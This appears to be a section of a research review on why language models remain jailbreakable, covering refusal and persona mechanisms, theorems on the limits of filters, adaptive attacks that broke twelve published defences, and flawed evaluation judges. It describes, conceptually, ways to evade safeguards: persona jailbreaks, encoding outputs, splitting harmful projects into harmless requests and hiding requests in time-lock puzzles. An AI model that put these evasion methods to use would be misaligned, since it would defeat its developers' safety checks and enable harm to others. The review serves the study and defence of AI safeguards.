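The single-direction account also combined two directions that *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found to be distinct, one for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Strengthening the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's internal judgement of the request. This is causal evidence that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it.

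In the multilingual tests, models seem to recognise some harmful requests and answer them anyway. Ifebi and colleagues trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. In all but the languages with the least training text, the detectors ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 85% of the time. Yet in some languages where the detectors worked this well, such as Swahili, the models often answered the harmful requests. The detectors did worse in the languages with the least text, so there the models may not have recognised the harm in the first place. These results are correlations, since a detector can pick up information that the model never uses. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that signs of harm inside a model become easier to detect as a harmful answer goes on, so a model can continue to recognise harm after it has failed to refuse.

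That is fairly good news for developers, because connecting an existing signal should be easier than creating one. *HARC* (2026) trains models to link the harmfulness direction to the refusal direction, both while reading the request and while answering, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

But a fix for one weakness may not carry over to others. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts of 35 types and trained detectors to predict from a model's internal activity whether an attempt would succeed. On attack types seen in training, the best detectors were right over 80% of the time for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two. On unseen types, average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many detectors did worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks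 exploit different features, but this part of the evidence is only suggestive, because detectors that had overfitted their training examples would fail in the same way. When they changed the internal activity in the ways their detectors indicated, compliance rose or fell as predicted, which shows that at least some of the features they found influence the outcome.

### The assistant as one character among many

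A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a doctor's letter, a pirate's speech or a villain's monologue. Later training teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. On the persona account, some jailbreaks work by moving the model away from this character and towards another that would comply.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested the idea on three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each one. The main difference between roles was nearly the same in all three models, with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and reviewer at the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluator end. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activity when it answers as itself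 minus its average activity across the other roles.

The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When the researchers strengthened it in two models that had not yet had this training, the models more often described themselves in terms that suit therapists and consultants. Assistant training appears to build the assistant from helpful human characters that the model had already learned from its earlier training text.

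Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions asked without a persona. Pushing the models towards the assistant end of the axis substantially reduced the harmful answers, which shows that a model's position on the axis affects how often it gives them. Often the model still engaged with the question but redirected it to something harmless.

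The link between drift and harm is weaker. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues had a model play a role, measured its position on the axis, and then asked it a harmful question. Distance from the assistant correlated with harmful answers at r = 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models also drifted without any attack, especially in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI, while conversations about coding kept them close to the assistant.

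Lu and colleagues turned the axis into a defence called activation capping. Whenever the model's activity falls below a chosen point on the axis, the software moves it back up to that point. In the two models they tested, capping cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. A model that had given harmful answers 80% of the time would still give them about a third of the time. They chose the best settings using these same kinds of tests, and didn't try attacks designed to get around the cap. They also didn't test any leading commercial models or any models that reason at length before answering.

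The persona account explains only some jailbreaks. For example, it does little to explain requests that succeed because of the language they are written in. It also overlaps with competing objectives, because models learn to follow instructions, including instructions to play a role.

### The same question from different people

The right response to a question depends on both its text and the user's purpose, but a language model receives only the text. Even a model that did exactly what its developer wanted would face this problem, which image classifiers don't have because the correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on who submits it. A question about which medicines are dangerous together might come from a nurse, a worried parent or a poisoner, and all three might type the same words. If they do, no amount of training can teach the model to tell them apart.

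The developer can only choose a policy for everyone who sends x. Suppose a share q of them would misuse the answer, each causing harm c on average, and each of the others would gain a benefit b. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − q) × b > q × c

If one sender in a thousand is malicious, the developer should answer unless the harm from a misuser is more than 999 times the benefit to an honest user. Nobody knows the share of malicious senders, the benefit or the harm precisely, and people disagree about how to weigh them. The dispute over whether Claude Fable 5 had been jailbroken when it found software flaws was partly a disagreement of this kind, since defenders and attackers both want to know where the flaws are.

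Attackers can lie about why they want information. If a model believes everyone who claims to be a nurse, it will help some poisoners, but if it believes no one, it will turn real nurses away. Such requests fall where helpful and harmful answers overlap in the scheme of Peláez-González and colleagues, and training examples from this region will push a model both to answer and to refuse. Making the model more cautious overall doesn't resolve the conflict, because it will refuse more nurses as well as more poisoners. Strengthening any refusal direction had a similar effect in Joad and colleagues' experiments.

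The ambiguity is worse in some fields than in others. Complete instructions for making a nerve agent could do so much harm that the model should refuse to give them even if almost everyone who asks is honest, so the training target is clear. The target is least clear in fields such as computer security and biology, where the same knowledge serves defence and attack, and where a dangerous project can consist largely of questions that are harmless on their own. In these fields, a company can learn more by checking who its customers are than by training its model to analyse their requests more closely.

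## Has anyone proved that jailbreaks cannot be prevented?

No, although the titles of several papers suggest otherwise. Each paper proves something narrower, either that a jailbreak exists for an idealised kind of model or that a certain kind of filter must sometimes make mistakes. None proves that a company can't make harmful help too hard to get for the attackers it worries about. The proofs also don't apply if a developer can build a system that doesn't meet their assumptions.

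### The prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of two text generators, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

Safety training makes α, the weight of the bad generator, very small. But α describes the model only before it has read anything. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

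odds of bad to good = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt)

If the bad generator is far more likely than the good one to have produced the prompt, the model continues the text much as the bad generator would.

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to come from the bad generator as from the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad generator by 7.4, a shift of 2 nats. After about 7 sentences, the odds have grown by a factor of about a million and are roughly even.

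| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad generator |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

Because each sentence multiplies the odds, an attacker would need only about three and a half more sentences if α were a thousand times smaller.

The theorem assumes that the two generators stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence from the bad one shifts the odds by at least d nats on average. It also assumes that the bad generator behaves badly after every possible prompt. There is then a prompt of

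(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

sentences that makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad generator is certain to, with a gap of at most ε on a scale from −1 to 1. With the numbers above and ε = 0.01, that is about 10 sentences. The proof lets the bad generator write the prompt, since its own text is, on average, evidence for it.

The theorem shows that a prompt can make the model nearly certain to behave like the bad generator. It does not show that an attacker can make any possible output nearly certain, though people often read it that way, and the paper's summary encourages this misreading by referring to "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". If the bad generator gives correct nerve-agent instructions in 5% of its answers, the prompt raises the model's rate to about 5%, not to 100%. A worse generator might always give the instructions, but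 the theorem would cover it only if it met the same two conditions. If the generators in the example became indistinguishable after five sentences, the weight of the bad one would never rise above about 2%.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some simple defences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Choosing the best of n answers adds only ln(n)/d sentences to the attacker's prompt, or 2.3 in the example if n is 100. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good generator, so the attacker needs more text overall.

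Nobody can extract the bad generator from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a retrained copy of Llama-2-13B-chat as a stand-in. Text from the copy made the original model misbehave after about three sentences, much as the formula predicted. This supports the mechanism, but the behaviours tested were a disagreeable personality and hostility to immigration, which require no dangerous knowledge. The estimated shift per sentence was about five times as large for the safety-trained model as for one without safety training. The researchers conjecture from this that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

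### Harmful answers that training leaves possible

The mixture argument needs α above zero, which is true of common training methods because they never reduce the probability of a harmful answer to exactly zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call such training support-preserving, meaning that any answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. They also put simple filters around a range of models and found that the rate of harmful answers fell as the filters used more computation, but levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining answers counted as harmful may have been harmless.

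Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, try to calculate how likely a jailbreak is when harmful answers remain possible. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to build a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. The model's probabilities for the n possible answers define a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the model counts as jailbroken if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. The attacker is "bounded", which means that a change of query can move the point by a distance of up to ε. The chance that a jailbreak exists within the attacker's reach is then at least

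1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

where Φ is the normal distribution function and a depends on p and on how many of the answers are harmful. The number γ compares training with random choice. It is the highest density of trained models anywhere in the safest region, which the attacker can't reach the harmful zone from, relative to picking points at random.

When there are very many dimensions, widening the harmful region by a small distance can make it cover nearly everything, as in the geometric argument about image classifiers. With 10,001 possible answers, a = 0, ε = 0.03 and γ = 1, the formula gives 99.9%.

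But γ = 1 means that safety training does no better than choosing the probabilities at random. If training reliably put models in the safest region, γ would be at least 740 in this example and the bound would fall to zero. The bound on the chance of a jailbreak is therefore high only if training has failed to make models very safe. Su and colleagues argue that it will usually fail, because there are far more ways to write a harmful answer than developers can match with safe examples. The bound also applies to the chance that training produces a model that can be jailbroken, not the chance that a given attack on that model succeeds. The theorem assumes that the attacker can find the right query, so it can't show that finding one is easy.

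Su and colleagues also changed the training penalty that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour. For harmful requests, the changed penalty kept the model close to how the starting model answered a safer version of the request. With this change, the average attack success rate on a small open model fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another.

### Can a filter judge what a text means?

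*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can catch all of a language model's mistakes. The argument uses a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no program can examine the code of every other program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Language models write code, so no filter can always tell whether their code is malicious.

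The proof starts with any program A and a second program that runs A and then, if A finishes, deletes the user's files. The second program does harm exactly when A finishes. A filter that always recognised harmful programs could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. For a model that can produce every finite text, such a filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a text violates it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on code that would ever take a harmful action is not. Under an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted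 texts.

Real models, however, stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs. The theorem doesn't apply to them, because a huge lookup table could in principle classify every output correctly. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem has the same limitation, but they note that detecting malware is still hard in practice.

A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. If a finite list of texts covered 99.9% of ordinary use, a filter could pass the permitted texts on the list and block everything else. It would never pass anything forbidden, and it would wrongly block less than 0.1% of ordinary outputs. Nobody could write such a list for a real chatbot, but Amer and colleagues use this argument to show that undecidability alone does not imply a minimum rate of over-refusal.

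But a low average error does not limit the damage from attackers. If one use in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time and causes $10 billion of damage with each success, the expected loss is $100 per use, even if the filter makes no errors on other uses.

It can also be easier to stop a harmful action than to predict it. No filter can always tell from a program's code whether the program will eventually take an action on a list of harmful ones. But a monitor that sees each action before it happens and can block it only has to check whether that action is on the list. This works for AI agents that act through software, but not when the harm lies in text that a person reads. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is safe.

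Glukhov and colleagues have a second theorem that does apply to outputs of limited length. Suppose the model can encode its output in any way a user describes, and the user can decode it. Any permitted text might then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, because some encoding turns one into the other. A filter that sees only the output and must block every possible encoding of forbidden text has to block everything or nothing.

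That theorem requires certainty, but a real filter can rely on probabilities. An attacker who doesn't yet know the forbidden text can't easily choose a code that makes it read like a cake recipe. The coded text will often be gibberish instead, which a filter can block. Current models also make mistakes when they apply complicated codes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result doesn't cover filters that read the user's request as well as the answer.

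### Harmful projects made of harmless parts

A filter might classify every answer correctly and still fail to stop a harmful project. Glukhov and colleagues use the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore access. Many of its components have ordinary uses, and a user could request each one in a separate conversation. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't determine what the user will build from the answers. It can't block every component either, since almost any text is a component of something harmful.

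Even if a model could give only two different answers, a user could in principle extract any forbidden text from it, because each answer can carry one bit of information. A page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 16,000 answers. The model would have to get all of them right, and any filter on the requests would have to miss what the user was doing, so few people would find the attack worth the trouble.

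Ordinary projects need far fewer parts, but the user has to know what to ask for and how to combine the answers. Every forbidden text consists of letters, and any chatbot will print the alphabet, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the text. Dividing up a project therefore helps experts much more than novices. The result depends on one text being able to serve many purposes, so classifying single answers more accurately can't remove the problem.

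### Can a weaker filter guard a stronger model?

Companies want filters that cost much less to run than the model, because every request has to pass through them. *Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024), a self-described work in progress, offers two proofs that such filters must fail.

Rao and colleagues' first proof does not establish that some models have no accurate jailbreak classifier. They take the most powerful model that anyone can jailbreak and suppose that it has an accurate classifier. Adding the classifier would produce a better model, which they treat as a contradiction. But if the classifier is perfect, nobody can jailbreak the combined model, so the original is still the most powerful jailbreakable one and there is no contradiction. If the classifier is only nearly perfect, the argument needs a most powerful jailbreakable model to exist. They assume this without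 proof, and there might be none, just as there is no largest number below 1.

Their second claim is that a weaker model can never detect every jailbreak of a stronger one, because a jailbreak could rely on a skill that the weaker model lacks, such as reading Tamil. That is plausible, but the proof relies on the assumption that a model that is worse at a skill can't judge any text involving it. A filter that can't read Tamil could also block all Tamil text, although this would turn away Tamil speakers. Rao and colleagues tested the claim with three jailbreaks in Tamil on three models. GPT-4o, the strongest, correctly judged all six answers from the other two models but only one of its own three. The weakest model judged none of the nine answers correctly. These results fit the claim, but nine answers are very little evidence.

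*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more rigorous argument based on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the classic version, the solver has to square a number t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time, where n is the product of two secret primes. The creator knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. If t is a billion and n has about 600 digits, the creator needs only a few thousand steps, but everyone else apparently needs a billion. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so using more computers doesn't help.

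In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The locked request looks like random digits, which would stand out in a prompt, so the attacker uses them in place of the random draws a text generator makes when choosing words. The resulting prompt looks like any other harmless prompt. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. To recognise such prompts, a filter would have to extract information about the solution faster than the proof assumes is possible.

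This gives the theorem that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and an attacker for which no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the attacker's harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The attacker runs about as fast as the source. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which has not been proved. A quantum computer could break the classic version of these puzzles, though cryptographers have proposed others.

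The theorem's main limit is that Ball and colleagues designed the model for the proof. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, since no ordinary chatbot searches its prompts for hidden puzzles. They have therefore proved that no fast filter works for every possible model, but a good one might still exist for Claude or Gemini. They argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks before, including the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a system on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence that current models have the weakness.

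The theorem also applies only to filters outside the model. A detector that reads the model's internal activity can use the results of the model's computation, including the solution to any puzzle the model has solved. Using such detectors is consistent with Ball and colleagues' conclusion that a safe system can't separate intelligence from judgement.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about filters on answers, and this one holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But here they choose the definition of harm as well as the model, and count an answer as harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution. They note that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for a weapon may well be easy to recognise, but their example of a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers may not be.

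### Results about smoothness

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. They give each prompt a danger score and call it safe if the score is below a threshold. They prove that no wrapper can do all of the following:

- leave every safe prompt unchanged
- rewrite similar prompts in similar ways
- make every output safe

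If we gradually change a safe prompt into an unsafe one, we reach a prompt exactly at the threshold, which does not count as safe. The wrapper leaves every prompt below the threshold unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave the threshold prompt unchanged.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so the mathematics is sound. But the basic theorem guarantees only a borderline prompt. To prove that some outputs are clearly unsafe, they have to assume that danger rises steeply near the threshold. Because text changes in separate steps, they also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a wrapper that makes everything safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a failure, since a system that refuses does much the same thing when it gives one stock reply to many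 harmful requests. The theorem excludes safety training, filters on answers and classifiers that reject prompts outright, so it does not apply to the main defences.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) contains a related proof about the model itself. It assumes that the network computes an analytic function, which is so smooth that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere else. Such a network can't exactly match one ideal function on harmful inputs and a different one on harmless inputs. But the proof sets no minimum size for the error, so the network may still come very close to both. For example, the function 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) is analytic and never equals a sudden step from 0 to 1, but a large k makes the difference negligible except very near x = 0.

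### From theorem to practice

A model that refuses every request is safe, so these theorems all have to assume that the model remains somewhat useful. Wolf and colleagues assume that the bad generator still has some weight, Ball and colleagues require the filter to accept harmless prompts, and Bhatt and colleagues require the wrapper to leave safe prompts unchanged. These assumptions are reasonable because nobody wants a model that refuses everything. But they make the theorems about a tradeoff between safety and usefulness, and none of the theorems shows that safety requires giving up much usefulness. A company might accept a filter that wrongly blocks one harmless biology question in a thousand.

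A more serious limitation is that proving a jailbreak exists doesn't prove that anyone can find it. A 12-character password drawn at random from the 94 characters on a standard keyboard has about 5 × 10^23 possibilities, and trying them all at a billion guesses per second would take 15 million years. The ten-sentence prompt in Wolf and colleagues' theorem may likewise be impossible to find. If a sentence has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are 10^1,000 possible ten-sentence texts.

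Wolf and colleagues partly answer this objection by proving that most sufficiently long texts from the bad generator would work, so anyone who had that generator could easily find a jailbreak. They acknowledge that attackers don't have it, but their experiment suggests that someone with a model's weights can make a usable substitute. The theorem gives no estimate of how hard the search would be for someone who can only send prompts to a company's model. Su and colleagues assume a capable attacker from the start, and the two results about smoothness show only that jailbreaks exist. Ball and colleagues prove that a fast attacker exists, but for a specially designed model. The objection is weakest against the argument about harmless parts, because an expert who knows which parts to request may not need to search at all.

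The comparison with passwords understates the attacker's advantage, however, because a partly helpful answer can guide the next attempt. Cryptographers can also show that breaking some systems is as hard as solving a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve efficiently for decades. None of these papers contains a comparable argument that jailbreaks are hard to find in any useful model. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether jailbreaks are easy or hard to find, and for real systems this has to be measured.

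Monitoring and bans make further assumptions false. The argument about harmless parts assumes that the filter sees each conversation separately, but a company can link the conversations on an account and look for a pattern. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend user monitoring and access controls. The argument still applies if the attacker spreads the parts over accounts that the company can't link, or over several companies' models.

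Monitoring also weakens Wolf and colleagues' result. In their mixture, a prompt works only if the bad generator is much more likely to write it than the good one. A monitor that could estimate the ratio of these likelihoods would provide strong evidence of an attack, and bans would limit how many prompts the attacker could try. Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompts still holds if monitoring is limited to fast checks of the prompts, because those prompts are designed to look harmless. It fails if the monitor checks the answers and the harm in them is easy to recognise.

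Filters, monitoring and bans don't protect a model whose weights are public. Attackers can also use the weights to build a substitute for the bad generator.

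## Why do defences that look strong fail under harder tests?

Researchers have often greatly overestimated how well defences stop jailbreaks. Typically, a team tests a new defence against known attacks and reports that almost none succeed. Someone else then designs an adaptive attack, meaning one aimed at that particular defence, and it succeeds most of the time. The same happened with image classifiers, where Athalye and colleagues (2018), Tramèr and colleagues (2020) and others bypassed more than 50 published defences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025). Often they needed only standard methods that already existed when the defences were published.

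### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for language models. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection by third parties, but they use similar techniques.

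| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attack examples | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attack examples | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attack examples | 96% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions | Over 95% |
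| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | Bypassed in every test |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The fixed attacks in a standard test had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on the same test. Training on attack examples failed even though adversarial training is the best defence image researchers have. Nasr and colleagues point out that the three defences trained this way used examples that were weak or prepared in advance, whereas image researchers keep searching for new attacks during training.

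Over 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes by trying to get past some of the prompt-injection defences, and they beat every challenge. On a subset of cases that both people and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the people collectively in 100%.

Most individual submissions failed. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions worked against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, and 0.4% worked when MELON protected it. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 6 tries without MELON and about 170 with it. MELON made that model much harder to attack but did not make it safe. For one version of GPT-5, MELON did not lower the success rate, which was 1.9% without it and 2.4% with it.

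Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. They gave their automated attackers ample computing power and, when testing filters, the detector's confidence score, which ordinary users don't normally see. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of chips is far less secure than good cryptography. That's true, but a company might still be glad to make attackers do that much work if it can also ban them.

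They mainly recommend that anyone who proposes a defence first try hard to break it, using attacks tailored to it and testers who know how it works. They also want researchers to release their code so that others can try. Surviving an automated attack is necessary but not sufficient to show that a defence is robust. No experiment of this kind can prove robustness, so the best possible result is that a serious attempt to break the defence fails.

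The survey *SoK* shows how different a defence can look without this step. It tested Circuit Breakers against 13 published attacks on two small open models and measured

defence success rate = (α − α_d) / α

where α is the attack success rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it. The average was about 72% on one model and 77% on the other, and the survey concluded that Circuit Breakers provides overall protection. The adaptive attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded every time on requests from the same standard collection, HarmBench. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

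### What a test with no successes can show

Suppose a tester makes 300 random trials of a defence and none of the attacks succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If jailbreak attempts succeeded 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts would all fail with a probability of about 5%. A higher rate would make that even less likely. A tester who sees 300 failures in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1%. For n trials without a success, the limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Lowering the limit to one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 trials without a success.

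Even then, the limit applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. It is a limit on the average failure rate, but an attacker looks for the inputs that work best. If the 300 trials come from a collection of old jailbreaks, the result gives no information about an attack unlike any in the collection. MetaSecAlign's failure rate rose from 2% to 96% when the attackers chose their own inputs, and more trials with the old inputs would not have revealed the problem.

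Fixed test sets have other weaknesses. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but many test sets contain similar requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a popular collection, are for bomb-making instructions. Developers can also use public attacks when they build a defence, so a good score may only show that the defence recognises those attacks.

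### Answers that only look harmful

Tests can also make attacks look stronger than they are. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack whose inventors had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4, but the answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The inventors had counted such answers as successes because the model hadn't refused.

Souly and colleagues then built StrongREJECT, an automated judge that uses a language model to score each answer:

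score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while "specific" and "convincing" each run from 0 to 1. A vague, implausible answer therefore scores no better than a refusal. "A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases scored answers 0.484 too high on average, while the StrongREJECT judge scored them 0.012 too high. The paper also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, which helps explain why so many apparent successes are useless.

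Nguyen and colleagues examined one such case, the attack that scored 96.0% with this kind of simple judge and 2.7% with a stricter one. They reviewed 50 answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

Better judges still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. StrongREJECT agreed with people on 89.5% of the first set and 93.0% of the second. The judge from JailbreakBench, another standard test, agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the answers it counted as successes were real successes. A judge could be right about most of that set just by recognising failures, because only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes.

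*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. People labelled 6,642 answers from four open models, and four automated judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of those answers. One of the judges was HarmBench's, which had agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers in Mu's first set. The results probably differ mainly because a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful. That filter excluded plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so the result doesn't measure judges' accuracy on ordinary answers. It does suggest that judges are unreliable on the answers that decide whether an attack counts as a success.

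These mistakes accumulate when an attacker gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives harmful help will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 tries at each. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that made very many attempts per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

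Judge error can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the defence blocks every answer that the judge would label harmful. The defence then gets a perfect score, even if it lets through harmful answers that the judge misses.

Scoring errors don't account for the failures of the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that their attacks weren't exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. Errors by judges and weak test attacks also don't reliably cancel out, since a test can exaggerate the danger of old jailbreaks and still miss a new one completely.

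### Success rates that can't be compared

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The paper's attack generated 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while the rival got a single answer. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each undisguised request to an older Llama model 50 times, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Much of the success credited to an attack's technique may therefore come from repeated attempts.

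Some of the requests in that earlier study weren't harmful. One asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities clearly did.

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The measured rate is, on average,

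t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. If t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the first system, its measured rate is 46%. If t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for the second, its measured rate is 60%. The second system looks much less safe, but the two differ only in the kinds of errors the judge makes on their answers. In practice, the developers of one attack found that their judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

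A single success rate also doesn't show how many tokens an attack uses or how much results vary among its variants. *SoK* found that 20 of 28 earlier studies and surveys judged attacks by success rate alone. In its own tests, two attacks had similar average success rates over ten models, 57.7% and 54.6%. But on the one model for which it measured token use, the first attack used about 444,000 tokens per request and the second about 900. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that one attack can have many variants, so researchers should report how success varies among them.

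Commercial models are also hard to evaluate because companies change them without notice. When a published attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the company blocked that one attack or made the model more robust in general. They often can't repeat the original test either, because the old version is no longer available.

### Is research on defences making progress?

Rando and colleagues conclude from problems like these that the whole field is in trouble. They presented their argument at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, under the blunter title *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that research on attacks and defences progressed slowly even when the attacks were only small changes to pictures, and that the problems have since become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

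The problems are harder to define because researchers no longer agree on what counts as an attack. If someone pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the attacker has gained nothing. The problems are also harder to solve because nobody has a reliable way to search for the worst input. A simple program finds damaging changes to pictures better than any person can, but human experts still found the best text attacks when Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025. Developers therefore couldn't automatically produce the examples they most needed to train against. This also makes defences harder to evaluate, because any defence looks strong when it is tested only against weak attacks.

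Schwinn and colleagues describe a check that image researchers used for this last problem. An attacker who may change a picture without limit can always fool the classifier, if only by swapping in another picture. If a defence seems to survive such an attack, the test must be faulty. The check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks often fail on them even with no limit on the input, so a failed attack may mean either that the defence is good or that the attack is bad.

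Schwinn and colleagues therefore want researchers to work on simpler problems with measurable answers. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Everyone would then know that a successful attack exists and could check whether an attacker had obtained the key, without judging whether an answer is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues also call for more work on open models, shared leaderboards, and access to fixed versions of commercial models.

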